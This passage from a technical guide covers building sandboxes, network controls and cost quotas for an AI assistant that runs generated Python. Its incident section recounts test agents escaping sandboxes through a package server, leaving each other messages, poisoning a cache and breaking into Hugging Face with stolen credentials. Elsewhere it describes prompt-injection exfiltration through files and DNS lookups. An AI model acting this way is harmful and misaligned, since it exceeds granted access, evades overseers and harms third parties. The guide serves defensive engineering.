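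Running gVisor inside a rented virtual machine does not meet the National Cyber Security Centre's recommendation if several tenants' sandboxes share that machine. The virtual machine protects the cloud company from the tenants, but it does not protect the tenants from each other.

### Known limits of gVisor and microVMs

Neither boundary prevents side-channel attacks, in which one program extracts another's secrets from the processor's behavior, such as small differences in timing. gVisor's *Security Model* leaves defense against these attacks to the host, so the operator has to keep the host's kernel and the processor's firmware up to date. Customers for whom the risk is unacceptable need separate physical machines.

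gVisor also gives less separation for graphics processors, because it relays driver operations to the host's own drivers, according to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. Drivers are large and complicated programs. The assistant doesn't need a graphics processor, so its operator should leave this feature off.

A configuration mistake can start a container without gVisor, and it might go unnoticed because everything would still work. To check, the operator can run `dmesg`, which prints the kernel's log, in a new sandbox. In gVisor, it shows a made-up log with lines such as "Digging up root...".

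Some virtual machines contain agents better than others. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that a model with strong hacking skills escaped from an off-the-shelf virtual machine but not from Firecracker, though it made the Firecracker host lock up. A lock-up would stop every session on that host, so the operator should spread sandboxes over several hosts and keep the backend on a separate machine.

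Strong isolation can also hide what the code is doing. Customers' security teams asked Anthropic why their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine used by one of Anthropic's desktop products. Anthropic now lets them export event logs, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Before launch, the assistant's operator should decide what to record, such as each program's code, running time and exit status.

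In Anthropic's experience, gVisor and the virtual machine software have been dependable, but a network proxy that its own engineers wrote failed. A small operator will probably find the same, so most of the review effort should go into the code that creates sandboxes, copies files and controls network access.

### The life of a sandbox

The assistant's Python runner can follow the same five steps for every session.

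1. **Create.** The backend starts a sandbox from a fixed image with Python and the common packages. The image contains no user data and no secrets. The backend records which session owns the sandbox.
2. **Load.** After checking ownership, the backend copies in the files that belong to this session. It shouldn't connect a shared folder from the host, because a mistake in a path could then expose everyone's files.
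3. **Run.** The sandbox executes the model's program under the limits described below. A separate policy decides what it can contact over the network.
4. **Collect.** The backend takes text output and any files from one output folder, up to a fixed size. It accepts only ordinary files, because a link in that folder could point to something outside it.
5. **Destroy.** The backend deletes the whole sandbox, including its disk, memory and any temporary files.

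Step 5 has to happen after errors and cancellations too. If the backend crashes, it may never send the instruction, so a separate program should check every minute for sandboxes past their maximum age and delete them.

Operators can repeat steps 2 to 4 several times before destroying the sandbox. The model often writes a second program that uses a table loaded by the first, and keeping the sandbox avoids loading it again. The packages a session will need are also hard to predict at the start. Sivaraman and colleagues found that the agent imported new packages after its first run in 30.8% of 6,833 sessions. The image should therefore include more packages than the first program uses.

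### Reusing sandboxes and snapshots

A warm sandbox is one that the operator started before anyone needed it. A pool of warm sandboxes is safe if each has never held user data and goes to only one session. Returning a used sandbox to the pool is dangerous even after the last user's files are deleted, because a background process may still be running, or the user may have altered a Python package so that it copies the next person's data. The backend should destroy a used sandbox and create a new one.

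A small pool is enough for the assistant. If 15% of its 6,000 daily sessions start in the peak hour, that is 900 sessions, or one every four seconds. Even if it takes 17.4 seconds to prepare a replacement, only four or five sessions will start in that time. A pool of ten would cover most bursts and use 5 GiB of memory at 512 MiB each. A larger pool mostly wastes money. *AI agent sandboxing in 2026* (manveerc, 2026) gives the example of an operator who keeps 500 machines warm and uses 100.

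Snapshots carry a less obvious risk because every sandbox restored from the same one starts with identical memory, including any passwords, identifiers and random-number state present when the operator saved it. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) describes this problem for services such as AWS Lambda. If the snapshot already has Python's ordinary random-number generator loaded, two users who ask for a random sample of 100 customers could get the same row numbers. That would be harmless, but if a program used the same generator to create a password, one user could predict another's.

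The Linux Plumbers Conference talk *#snapsafe* (2022) explained that Linux can now reset its own random number generator after someone clones a virtual machine, but other generators and identifiers stay the same. AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises developers to create unique values only after the sandbox starts, and to use a cryptographic generator that takes its randomness from the operating system. The service can run a short program at each start to reset anything left over. Network connections saved in a snapshot may also need to be reopened.

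The operator should take the shared snapshot before any user's data arrives and rebuild it after every security update so that new sandboxes include the fix. Some services also snapshot a user's session when it goes idle. That snapshot contains the user's files and whatever else was in memory, so the backend should encrypt it, restore it only for that user and delete it with the session.

### Limits on what the code can use

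Without limits, one user's program could slow or stop everyone else's, even if it never escaped the sandbox. The operator could start with these limits and adjust them after measuring real sessions.

| Resource | Limit for one sandbox | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | One core | A miner taking the processor time of other sessions |
| Memory | 512 MiB | A huge table exhausting the host's memory |
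| Disk | 1 GiB and 10,000 files | A program filling the host's disk |
| Processes and threads | 64 | A fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself |
| Time | 60 seconds per run, 30 minutes in total | Endless loops and forgotten sessions |

Linux enforces most of these limits through control groups (cgroups), which apply them to a whole group of processes. gVisor relies on the host's cgroups to enforce them. With a microVM, the operator sets the guest's memory and number of processors when creating it, and should also put the virtual machine monitor in a cgroup on the host.

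The backend has to enforce the time limit from outside the sandbox, where the user's code can't change it. It should measure elapsed time as well as processor time, because a program that sleeps for an hour uses almost no processor time but still occupies memory. When time runs out, the backend has to stop every process the program started. *AgentCgroup* (2026) notes that Linux can kill a whole group of processes at once, including any that are just starting. It can do the same when a group runs out of memory, so that part of a job isn't left running.

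Some sandbox limits cause problems for ordinary software. Tan and colleagues warn that Python may count all the host's processors even when its sandbox can use only one. On a 64-processor host, a program that starts one worker per processor would then run slowly until it hit the process limit. The operator can set the usual thread-count variables to one in the image. Temporary folders may also count against the memory limit instead of the disk limit, because gVisor and many containers keep them in memory.

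A 512 MiB sandbox is enough for most small spreadsheets, but pandas can need several times a file's size. Piao and colleagues give 2 GB as an example for data-analysis agents. The backend could offer a 2 GiB sandbox for large files, which would use as much memory as four ordinary ones. *TideSand* (2026) tested a controller that instead varies the allowance by task, giving file tools and simple commands 256 MiB, package downloads 1 GiB and everything else the sandbox's full limit.

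When a program hits a limit, the backend should return an error that names the limit. An error such as "Out of memory at 512 MiB" lets the model try again with only the columns it needs, while a generic error may lead it to repeat the same program.

### How many sandboxes the assistant needs

The number of sandboxes in use at once is the rate at which sessions start multiplied by how long each session holds its sandbox. If 900 sessions start in the peak hour and each holds its sandbox for eight minutes, the assistant needs 900 × 8/60 = 120 sandboxes. At 512 MiB each, they need 60 GiB of memory. At 30 minutes per session, the assistant needs 450 sandboxes and 225 GiB.

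These figures are averages. If sessions start independently, the number in use varies around 120 with a standard deviation of about 11, the square root of 120. Allowing for three standard deviations above the average gives 153 sandboxes, which need about 77 GiB. Three hosts with 40 GiB each available for sandboxes would have enough memory even if one failed. A popular news story or a class of students would break the assumption of independence, so the backend also needs a queue for when the hosts are full.

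The operator can reduce the number of sandboxes in use by creating a new one for each run. If a session runs three programs and each needs a sandbox for 20 seconds, only 15 sandboxes are in use on average, with 7.5 GiB of memory in total. But each program then has to load the spreadsheet again, and the backend has to save any intermediate results that the next program needs.

As a compromise, the service can suspend an idle sandbox by saving its memory to disk, then restore it when the user returns, as AWS does with its microVMs. If each session lasts 30 minutes but its sandbox is in memory for only eight, the assistant would again need 60 GiB of memory on average, plus up to 165 GiB of disk for the 330 suspended sandboxes.

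An operator who allows each sandbox 512 MiB should buy enough memory for every sandbox to reach that limit, unless the system can reclaim memory from sandboxes while they wait for the language model. Most sandboxes use only part of their allowance, and at the 200 MB peak measured for the containers above, 120 of them would need only 24 GB. But on a public service, a group of attackers can deliberately push every sandbox to its limit. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports that on hosts with 8 to 16 GB, one baseline policy ran so short of memory that only 20% to 70% of attempts succeeded. The paper's proposed system avoided this by reclaiming memory from waiting microVMs.

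Processors are easier to share, because a program that has to wait for one runs slowly instead of crashing. If each of the 120 sandboxes runs code for a tenth of the time, they use 12 cores on average, but miners running in all of them would need 120. With only 24 cores, the operator should divide processor time equally among the sandboxes running code, so that an honest user still gets at least a fifth of a core.

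## Limiting what a sandbox can reach

A microVM keeps the model's program away from the host's kernel, but the program can still do a lot of harm if it has an internet connection. Suppose a user uploads the company payroll and a supplier's price list. Hidden text in the price list makes the model write a program that sends the payroll to an attacker's server. An ordinary network connection would let the program do this, and might also let it reach the operator's internal database.

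Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, counts such leaks as containment failures even when the virtual machine works as designed. Tuttle writes for Vercel, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes.

### Starting with no access

The operator should create every sandbox without network access, credentials or shared files, and add access only for a stated purpose. Before granting an exception, the operator should check whether a program outside the sandbox could do the job instead. For the assistant, one usually can, because the backend copies in the user's files, the web fetcher downloads pages and the broker calls the calendar. Most of the programs that the model writes therefore need no network access.

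According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, a new rented sandbox can contact the whole internet unless the customer sets a policy. Cloudflare (2026) describes a list of allowed hosts that, once set, blocks all others. The operator should include the policy in the request that creates the sandbox, so that no code runs before the policy applies.

Some network controls work only if programs follow them. For example, an environment variable can tell programs to send their traffic through a proxy, a server that relays requests, but a program can ignore the variable and connect directly. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a public scale that rates the strength of sandbox controls from 0 to 4. A control that the code can ignore scores 1, while leaving the resource out of the sandbox altogether, for instance by giving the sandbox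 no network device, scores 4. If a sandbox needs some network access, its firewall should run on the host, where a program that has taken over the microVM can't switch it off.

### An egress policy for the assistant

An egress allowlist names the outside destinations that a sandbox may contact and blocks all others. Suppose the operator adds currency conversion through an exchange-rate service that charges $0.001 per request. A program converting a year of sales may need rates for 250 days, so the operator lets the Python runner request them directly. The tools outside the sandbox also need network rules.

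| Component | What it may contact | Worst use of that access |
|---|---|---|
| Python runner | Nothing, or one proxy that requests exchange rates | Running up the exchange-rate bill |
| Web fetcher | Public websites over HTTPS | Sending private data in a web address |
| Calendar broker | The calendar service | Sending invitations the user didn't want |
| Package downloader | The public index of Python packages | Bringing in a malicious package |

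Vercel and Cloudflare let customers change the policy of a running sandbox, so the backend can open the exchange-rate connection only for sessions that need it. It should confirm that the change succeeded before it runs the next program. On Vercel, a new policy replaces the old one completely, so an update that omits a restriction removes it.

### Filtering by address, by name or through a proxy

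A firewall can decide what to allow by looking at the destination's numerical address, its name or the whole request.

| Method | What it suits | How code can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Any protocol, and private networks with fixed addresses | It contacts another site at an allowed address |
| Name | Encrypted connections to sites whose addresses change | It names an allowed site but sends the request to another site on the same servers |
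| Inspecting proxy | Rules about particular pages and actions | It misuses a permitted request, or exploits a flaw in the proxy |

Name filtering works because a program normally sends the site's name unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection. Vercel's firewall reads that name and passes the rest through without decrypting it. The program can put a different name inside the encrypted part, which is called domain fronting. Many hosting companies reject the mismatch, but if one accepts it, the request may reach a site that the operator never approved. Name filtering also can't distinguish between customers of a storage service who share a hostname, so an attacker could open an account there and have the code upload payroll data to it.

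An inspecting proxy decrypts the request, checks it and makes its own encrypted connection to the destination, so it can restrict the method and path as well as the site. The programs in the sandbox must trust a certificate that the proxy issues, and some need extra configuration to do so.

Firewall rules are easy to get wrong. In Vercel's firewall, a rule that adds a key to `POST` requests under `/v1/` still lets requests to other paths reach the site without the key. To block them, the customer has to add a final rule that rejects everything else. Allowed address ranges also override rules based on domain names, because code can connect directly to any address in the range.

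The assistant should use an inspecting proxy for the Python runner, because the code it runs is hostile and few requests are permitted. Name filtering is enough for the calendar broker, because the operator wrote its code. The web fetcher has to open sites that nobody can list in advance, so its firewall can only block the addresses it must never contact.

### Leaks through name lookups

Before connecting to `rates.example`, a program asks a name server for the site's numerical address. If that server doesn't know the answer, it asks the server responsible for the name. Someone who owns `attacker.example` controls the server for every name ending in it. A program can put data at the front of such a name and look it up, and the attacker can read the data from the query even if the program never connects to the attacker's site. A name can have at most 253 characters, which leaves room for about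 140 bytes of data, so a 20-kilobyte payroll would take about 140 lookups.

The security company BeyondTrust demonstrated this in a service much like the assistant's Python runner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that the researchers put instructions in a CSV file. When an agent analysed the file, the instructions influenced the Python code it generated, which used name lookups to fetch commands and return the results. The researchers could read files in the customer's cloud storage while the sandbox still showed network access as off.

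AWS said the behavior was intended and updated its documentation to explain that this mode allows DNS lookups. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that AWS told customers who needed complete isolation to run the tool in a private network they control, and recommended a DNS firewall. Customers who relied on the setting's name would not have known they needed either measure.

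The assistant's Python runner needs no DNS server. If a session uses exchange rates, the sandbox image can include the proxy's fixed address, and the proxy looks up the outside service itself. An operator who rents sandboxes should check how each setting treats DNS lookups. Vercel's strictest mode blocks them all, but a policy that lists only allowed address ranges leaves them unrestricted, even if all those ranges are private.

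### Metadata addresses, internal networks and redirects

A rented machine can get temporary cloud credentials by sending a request to a fixed metadata address, usually 169.254.169.254. The address works only from that machine, so the service often gives the credentials to any program that can contact it. If a sandbox shares the machine's network, the user's code can request them too.

How much the attacker gains depends on the machine's permissions. BeyondTrust's March research found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could have full access to the account's stored secrets and could read every storage bucket. The operator should block sandboxes from reaching the metadata address and, in case the block fails, give the machines that host them almost no cloud permissions.

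The web fetcher needs the same protection, although the operator's own programmers wrote it. A user can ask it to open an internal address, or a public page can redirect it to one. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, because the attacker uses the server's position in the network to make a request that the attacker couldn't make directly. The fetcher can check each page in this order:

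1. Reject any address that doesn't use HTTPS on the standard port.
2. Look up the name and reject the request if any result belongs to a private network, the machine itself or the metadata service. For the older kind of internet address, IPv4, these ranges include 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16, 127.0.0.0/8 and 169.254.0.0/16. IPv6 has its own equivalents.
3. Connect to the numerical address it has just checked, without looking up the name again.
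4. If the site sends a redirect, go back to step 1 with the new address, and stop after five redirects.

Step 3 matters because an attacker's name server can return a public address for the check and an internal one a second later. The list also has to include any public addresses used by the operator's internal services. A firewall on the fetcher's machine should block the same ranges in case the code has a bug.

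These checks don't stop the fetcher from sending data to a public site, as in the calendar theft. Once a session contains private data, the backend can apply much the same rule as for clickable links, and restrict the fetcher to addresses that appeared verbatim in the user's message or on a page it has already read. The model can still reveal something by its choice of link. An attacker whose page has 1,024 links would learn ten bits from each fetch, enough to pick out one employee among a thousand. Limiting the fetcher to addresses in the user's message prevents this leak too, but then the fetcher can't follow links.

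### Installing packages

Generated programs sometimes need a Python package that the sandbox image lacks. Giving the sandbox access to the public package index is risky because installing a package can run its developer's code. A program can also send data out of the sandbox by putting it in the name of the package it requests.

The code that starts the installation can also be vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that an AWS helper built an installation command from package names. BeyondTrust found that a specially written name could run other commands in the sandbox and, if the customer had attached a cloud role, expose that role's temporary credentials. AWS replaced the helper's list of forbidden characters with a stricter check, then fixed a second flaw after the researchers bypassed that check too. Neither flaw broke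 the microVM's isolation. AWS now advises customers not to pass package names from users or models to the helper.

Vercel's documentation suggests installing packages and downloading data first, then cutting off the network and starting the untrusted code. A malicious package would still be in the sandbox after the cut, but it couldn't send anything out. This order protects the assistant's users only if the backend loads their files after the cut. It also fails when an analysis turns out to need another package halfway through.

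For those cases, the backend can keep a table of approved packages, each at a fixed version. The model requests a package by name, and the backend looks it up, has the package downloader fetch the file, and copies it into the sandbox. The Python installer can then work offline. A user who needs an unapproved package has to wait for the operator to review it. That delay is acceptable for spreadsheet analysis but would frustrate programmers.

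### Adding a secret outside the sandbox

The exchange-rate service accepts requests only with the operator's key. If the key were in the sandbox, any program there could copy it, and a thief could use it for months. A credential-injecting proxy adds the key to requests outside the sandbox, so the code can use the service without having access to the key.

The program sends the proxy an ordinary request without a key, such as `GET /v1/rates?date=2026-03-02`. The proxy identifies the sandbox from its network connection, because the program could put a false identifier in the request. It checks that the session may use exchange rates, that the method and path are on its allowlist and that the date is valid. It then adds the key, sends the request to the service over a new encrypted connection and returns the response. Like the calendar broker, it must keep the key out of the response.

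This prevents theft of the key but not misuse of the requests that the proxy permits. A program that requested 50 rates a second for a 60-second run would cost the operator $3, more than twelve times the cached model cost of the sales question. A limit of 300 requests per session would cap the cost at 30 cents. The proxy can also reject requests that contain anything other than dates and currencies, which leave little room for private data.

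Other services are much harder to make safe this way. If the proxy added a key that could create public pages on a code-hosting site, a program could publish the payroll there without seeing the key. The operator has to restrict what the key permits, just as the calendar broker limits what it does with a user's token.

The proxy also has to tie each key to its destination. Docker's sandboxes for coding agents keep keys in a proxy on the host. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found a flaw in how that proxy enforced approved destinations. After a third-party add-on changed, the proxy could send a key to a destination the user had never approved. The flaw affected connections to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and the published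 findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. In the assistant's proxy, the operator should store each key with its one permitted hostname, in settings that neither the sandbox nor an add-on can change.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the sandboxes could use the network only to install packages through an internal server. That server ran JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet and kept copies.

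From 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the package server to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes one agent that took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls still blocked it, so it went through the package server, which those controls allowed it to reach.

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and went looking for them. They used Hugging Face users' credentials that they found already exposed online, along with flaws in the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intrusion began when a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploaded data. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later counted 41 such machines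 on which its agents had run code, and found that the agents had taken temporary credentials from the metadata service and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

OpenAI had already repaired the package server once. In May, agents had begun leaving each other messages on it, using a credential that OpenAI gave to many sandboxes. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked the routes the agents had exploited. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents found another way through the next day. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that one later Artifactory release listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Fixing the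 known flaws could not make the server safe to expose to hostile code while so many others remained undiscovered.

If code in a sandbox can take over a service on the allowlist, it can reach whatever that service can contact. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends defending a package server as if it faced the internet. Sandboxes should be able to download files from the server but not use its administration pages, and the server should be able to contact only the package indexes it serves. GitLab also recommends alerts for unusual traffic, such as large uploads or long connections. OpenAI went further and removed its package server, Artifactory, from its research sandboxes. It also added separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster, so that a program has to defeat both.

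Coder's chief executive argues in TechRadar that the escape reveals more about a poorly built sandbox than about the models. The package server's open route to the internet supports that view. But the server's maker didn't know about its flaws, and many companies run package servers in much the same way.

The assistant's own model is much less likely to attempt anything like this. OpenAI found that its production instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This doesn't stop an attacker with a free account, who can have another model write the exploit and paste it in for the Python runner to execute. The assistant's package downloader therefore serves the backend and accepts no connections from sandboxes. The exchange-rate proxy does accept them, so it should run on its own machine, hold only the one key and be able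 to contact only the exchange-rate service.

### When an approved server passes data on

An attacker can sometimes exploit an approved server without taking it over. In October 2026 the security start-up AIR disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filtering. Code could send data to an approved server in a form that made that server contact the attacker's server. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the technique relied on how servers handle digital certificates. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server, so its traffic looked normal.

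AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said that Vercel had asked for time to fix the flaw and didn't yet know how it would do so. Vercel didn't immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out.

About six weeks before the disclosure, Vercel had finished a two-week public challenge that offered researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking its sandbox, including the network controls (Vercel, 2026). A firewall tested this way still can't control what approved servers do with the data they receive. Each server added to the allowlist increases that risk, which is another reason to leave the network off for any session that doesn't need it.

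### Files that leave the sandbox

A program with no network access can still affect systems outside the sandbox through the files it produces. For example, the backend might save a table from one analysis so that the next can start faster. Python programmers often use the pickle format for this, but a pickle file can contain code that runs when another program loads it. If the backend loads the file to count its rows, the user's code runs on the backend, which holds the operator's secrets. The backend can safely store the file if it loads the file only in a new sandbox for the same user.

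*Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) raises the same problem for leading coding agents, because a component outside the sandbox may read their output. Coding agents are especially exposed because they normally produce files for other programs to run. A build script that looks harmless in a sandbox can take over a developer's laptop when the editor runs it automatically. The assistant mostly produces tables and charts, but several programs may still open them.

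| Output | What can go wrong outside | Safer handling |
|---|---|---|
| Chart image | A flaw in the thumbnail maker lets the file run code | Make thumbnails in a sandbox |
| ZIP archive | A 10 MB file expands to 10 GB, or writes outside its folder | Pass it to the user without unpacking it |
| Spreadsheet | A formula sends other cells to a website when the user opens it | Save the model's text as text, not as formulas |
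| File name | A script treats part of the name as a command | Store the file under a random name chosen by the backend |

Hugging Face's data-processing machines had the same weakness with incoming files, since opening a dataset could run code from it. Rapid7, a security company, advises operators to give such machines few privileges and no broad access to cloud credentials, and to separate them so that an attacker who controls one can't reach the rest. The assistant's thumbnail maker should follow the same rules, with a fresh sandbox for each user's files.

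Shared caches can carry a harmful file from one user to another. During the July incident, an agent replaced a trusted sandbox image in the package server's cache with one it controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. The assistant's sandboxes should never write to a cache that other users' sandboxes read. If compiled packages would save time, the operator can build them on a separate machine that runs no user code.

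The backend must not rely on the output of sandboxed code to establish what that code did, either. A program can print that a safety check passed even if it didn't. Its output can also carry a prompt injection from the supplier's price list back to the model.

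## Counting usage and enforcing quotas

The assistant needs a different measure of usage from the daily per-user request cap that many websites use, because one question can take a single model call or twenty, and the calls vary widely in cost.

### Why counting requests is not enough

Each call resends the history, so input grows faster than the number of calls. If the first call sends a prompt of *P* tokens and every call adds *T* tokens to the history, the total input over *N* calls is:

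*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

With *P* = 3,000 and *T* = 1,500, ten calls use 97,500 input tokens and twenty use 345,000. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, they cost $0.29 and $1.04, so doubling the calls multiplies the cost by about 3.5. Capping model calls instead of questions wouldn't solve this, since the first call sends 3,000 tokens and the twentieth sends 31,500.

Input is also only part of the cost. The table shows the costs when an agent takes ten calls to convert a year of sales into another currency. The prices are illustrative, and the provider uses a cache to read everything sent in an earlier call.

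| Item | Amount | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 16,500 tokens | $3 per million | $0.050 |
| Cached input | 81,000 tokens | $0.30 per million | $0.024 |
| Visible output | 5,000 tokens | $15 per million | $0.075 |
| Hidden reasoning | 10,000 tokens | $15 per million | $0.150 |
| Exchange rates | 250 requests | $0.001 each | $0.250 |
| Sandbox | 8 minutes | $0.06 an hour | $0.008 |
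| Total | | | $0.557 |

An operator who counted only input would record 7 of the 56 cents. Some models also generate hidden reasoning text before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company doesn't show developers this text but charges for it as output, and a reply can include from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

A plain token count is misleading too, because at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 1,000 output tokens cost as much as 200,000 tokens read from a cache. The assistant's quotas should therefore be in dollars. If a gateway can count only tokens, the operator may be able to weight each kind of token. Envoy AI Gateway's *Usage-based Rate Limiting* gives an example formula that counts a cached token as 0.1 and an output token as 1.5. For Claude Fable 5.2, the right weights would be 0.025 and 5.

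### The usage record

The backend should write one record for every model call, paid tool request and period of sandbox time. This is the record for one model call:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `event_id` | `"e_91c4"` | Identifies this charge, so the backend can't record it twice |
| `request_id` | `"r_58b0"` | Groups everything the backend did for one question |
| `session_id` | `"s_7f3a91"` | Lets the backend add up the session's cost |
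| `user_id`, `tenant_id` | `1182`, none | Show whose quotas to charge, and come from the login record |
| `resource` | `"claude-fable-5.2"` | Names the model, tool or sandbox size |
| `provider_id` | `"msg_7d20"` | Matches the record to the provider's own |
| `input_new`, `input_cached` | `750`, `8000` | Separate input tokens with different prices |
| `output`, `reasoning` | `1310`, `900` | Give the total output and how much of it was reasoning |
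| `units` | none | Counts tool requests or seconds of sandbox time |
| `price_list` | `"2026-12-01"` | Shows which prices the backend used |
| `reserved`, `cost` | `150000`, `60000` | Give the highest likely cost and the actual cost |
| `status` | `"settled"` | Shows whether the cost is reserved, settled or estimated |
| `started`, `ended` | two times | Show which day's quota to charge |

The amounts are stored as whole millionths of a dollar, which avoids the rounding errors that build up when a program adds thousands of decimal fractions. The record doesn't need the text of the question, and leaving it out prevents people who handle billing from reading users' chats.

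Providers report cached input differently. OpenAI includes it in the total input, according to *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on its forum. Amazon Bedrock leaves it out of the main input count. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives an example with 3,000 tokens in that count and another 4,000 read from a cache. Code written for OpenAI would subtract the 4,000 from the 3,000 and record −1,000 tokens of new input. The backend should convert each provider's report into the same fields before it applies any prices.

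It should also refuse to call a model that has no price. In the gateway that Pangolin's *Budgets* describes, a call to a model missing from the price list gets no dollar amount, so the call doesn't count toward a dollar limit.

### Retries and duplicate records

The backend may save a usage record but lose its connection to the database before the confirmation arrives. It then has to save the record again, in case the first attempt failed. If the database requires every `event_id` to be unique, it rejects the duplicate and the user pays only once.

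If a model call times out, the backend can't tell whether the provider ran it, and the provider may charge for both the original call and the retry. Each attempt therefore needs its own `event_id`, but both keep the same `request_id`. The operator can choose not to charge the user for the failed attempt but should still count it against the whole service's budget.

Retries multiply when several programs make them independently. If the backend, the gateway and the provider's software library each try three times, one failing call can become 27. Only one of them should retry, and it should wait longer and recheck the budget before each new attempt.

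The program also needs to distinguish errors that are worth retrying from those that aren't. Microsoft's Azure gateway returns error 429 when a caller sends requests too quickly and 403 when the caller has used up a quota. Retrying after a few seconds can help with a 429, but a 403 won't clear that soon.

### Reserving money before a call

Suppose a user with a limit of $1.00 a day has spent $0.80 and sends a question from each of two browser tabs at the same time. Each question needs a model call with 8,750 input tokens and at most 2,000 output tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, each call costs up to $0.15.

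If the backend checks the balance in one step and adds the cost in a later one, it can read $0.80 for both calls before adding the cost of either. Each call would bring the total to $0.95, so the backend admits both, and the user could end the day at $1.10.

To prevent this, the backend reserves the money in the same database operation that checks the limit:

`UPDATE budgets SET reserved = reserved + 150000 WHERE user_id = 1182 AND spent + reserved + 150000 <= 1000000`

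The operation is atomic, so no other update to the same balance can take effect halfway through it. One call reserves $0.15. The other would bring the total to $1.10, so its update changes nothing and the backend refuses the call.

The admitted call turns out to cost $0.06, because the provider read 8,000 of the input tokens from a cache and the model wrote only 1,310 tokens. The backend settles the reservation by removing $0.15 from `reserved` and adding $0.06 to `spent`. The balance is now $0.86. The backend should change the balance and the record's status in one transaction, so that a crash can't leave only one of them updated.

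The refused call still doesn't fit, since $0.86 plus $0.15 is $1.01. With a maximum of 1,750 output tokens instead of 2,000, it would need only $0.14, and the backend could admit it.

A crash can also leave a reservation unsettled, which blocks the user from spending that money. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* suggests temporarily switching reservations off when this happens, but warns that simultaneous requests can then exceed the budget. It is safer to check every minute for reservations older than the longest possible call and settle them at an estimated cost.

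The backend also needs to reserve money for paid tools. To allow the limit of 300 exchange-rate requests per session, it would have to reserve $0.30, which this user doesn't have. It could instead reserve $0.10 and allow 100 requests.

### What Khan's study found

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets between 2023 and April 2026. Khan searched the public GitHub issue trackers of 21 agent-software projects for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway". The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because a fault made it summarise its history repeatedly.

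A second person classified the reports independently and mostly agreed with Khan about which were confirmed problems. The two agreed much less about causes, so the breakdown by cause is only a rough guide. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 reports in a wider set that also included feature requests and gaps developers had acknowledged.

Khan chose projects partly because they showed signs of budget problems, so the incidents show that overruns recur in independently written software, but not how common they are. These overruns were also accidental, and an attacker trying to run up a bill could cause much larger ones.

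Khan also reproduced the mistake from the two-tab example. Three agents shared a budget of $0.00060, and each made one call that cost $0.00023. In the faulty program, each agent checked the balance before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so they spent $0.00069 and went over budget in all 30 runs. Khan then added a reservation and a lock, which allows only one agent at a time to check and reserve. None of the 30 runs with this change went over budget, because in each run one agent made its call and the program refused the other two.

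These runs used the model's most predictable setting, so they were close to one run repeated 30 times. They show how the mistake causes an overrun, but not how often real services make that mistake.

Khan's remedy is a library for Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that uses the same value twice. With the library, a program that lets two agents spend the same budget won't compile. The programmer can split the budget between them, but the shares may be too small. When $0.00060 was split three ways, no agent could afford its reservation, so none ran.

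For a single agent, a four-line Python counter stayed within budget just as well. Khan's library protects a budget only within one program, but the assistant may run on several servers. The database update above works for all of them, whatever language the backend uses.

### How much to reserve

The output limit usually affects the size of a reservation most. In an AWS re:Post example, a Claude Sonnet call sets no limit, so AWS holds 65,000 tokens of the customer's quota, 64,000 of them for output, and the reply uses only 100. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a reservation of that size would be $2.57, more than twice the user's daily limit. The backend should set an output limit on every call, based on the length of past replies.

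The backend also has to estimate the input before the provider counts it. Khan's default method estimates tokens from the request's length in bytes and adds a safety margin. Its reservations averaged 6.20 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.51. The $0.15 reservation for a $0.06 call is close to the median ratio. At the average ratio, the backend would have reserved $0.37 and refused both questions, even though the user had $0.20 left.

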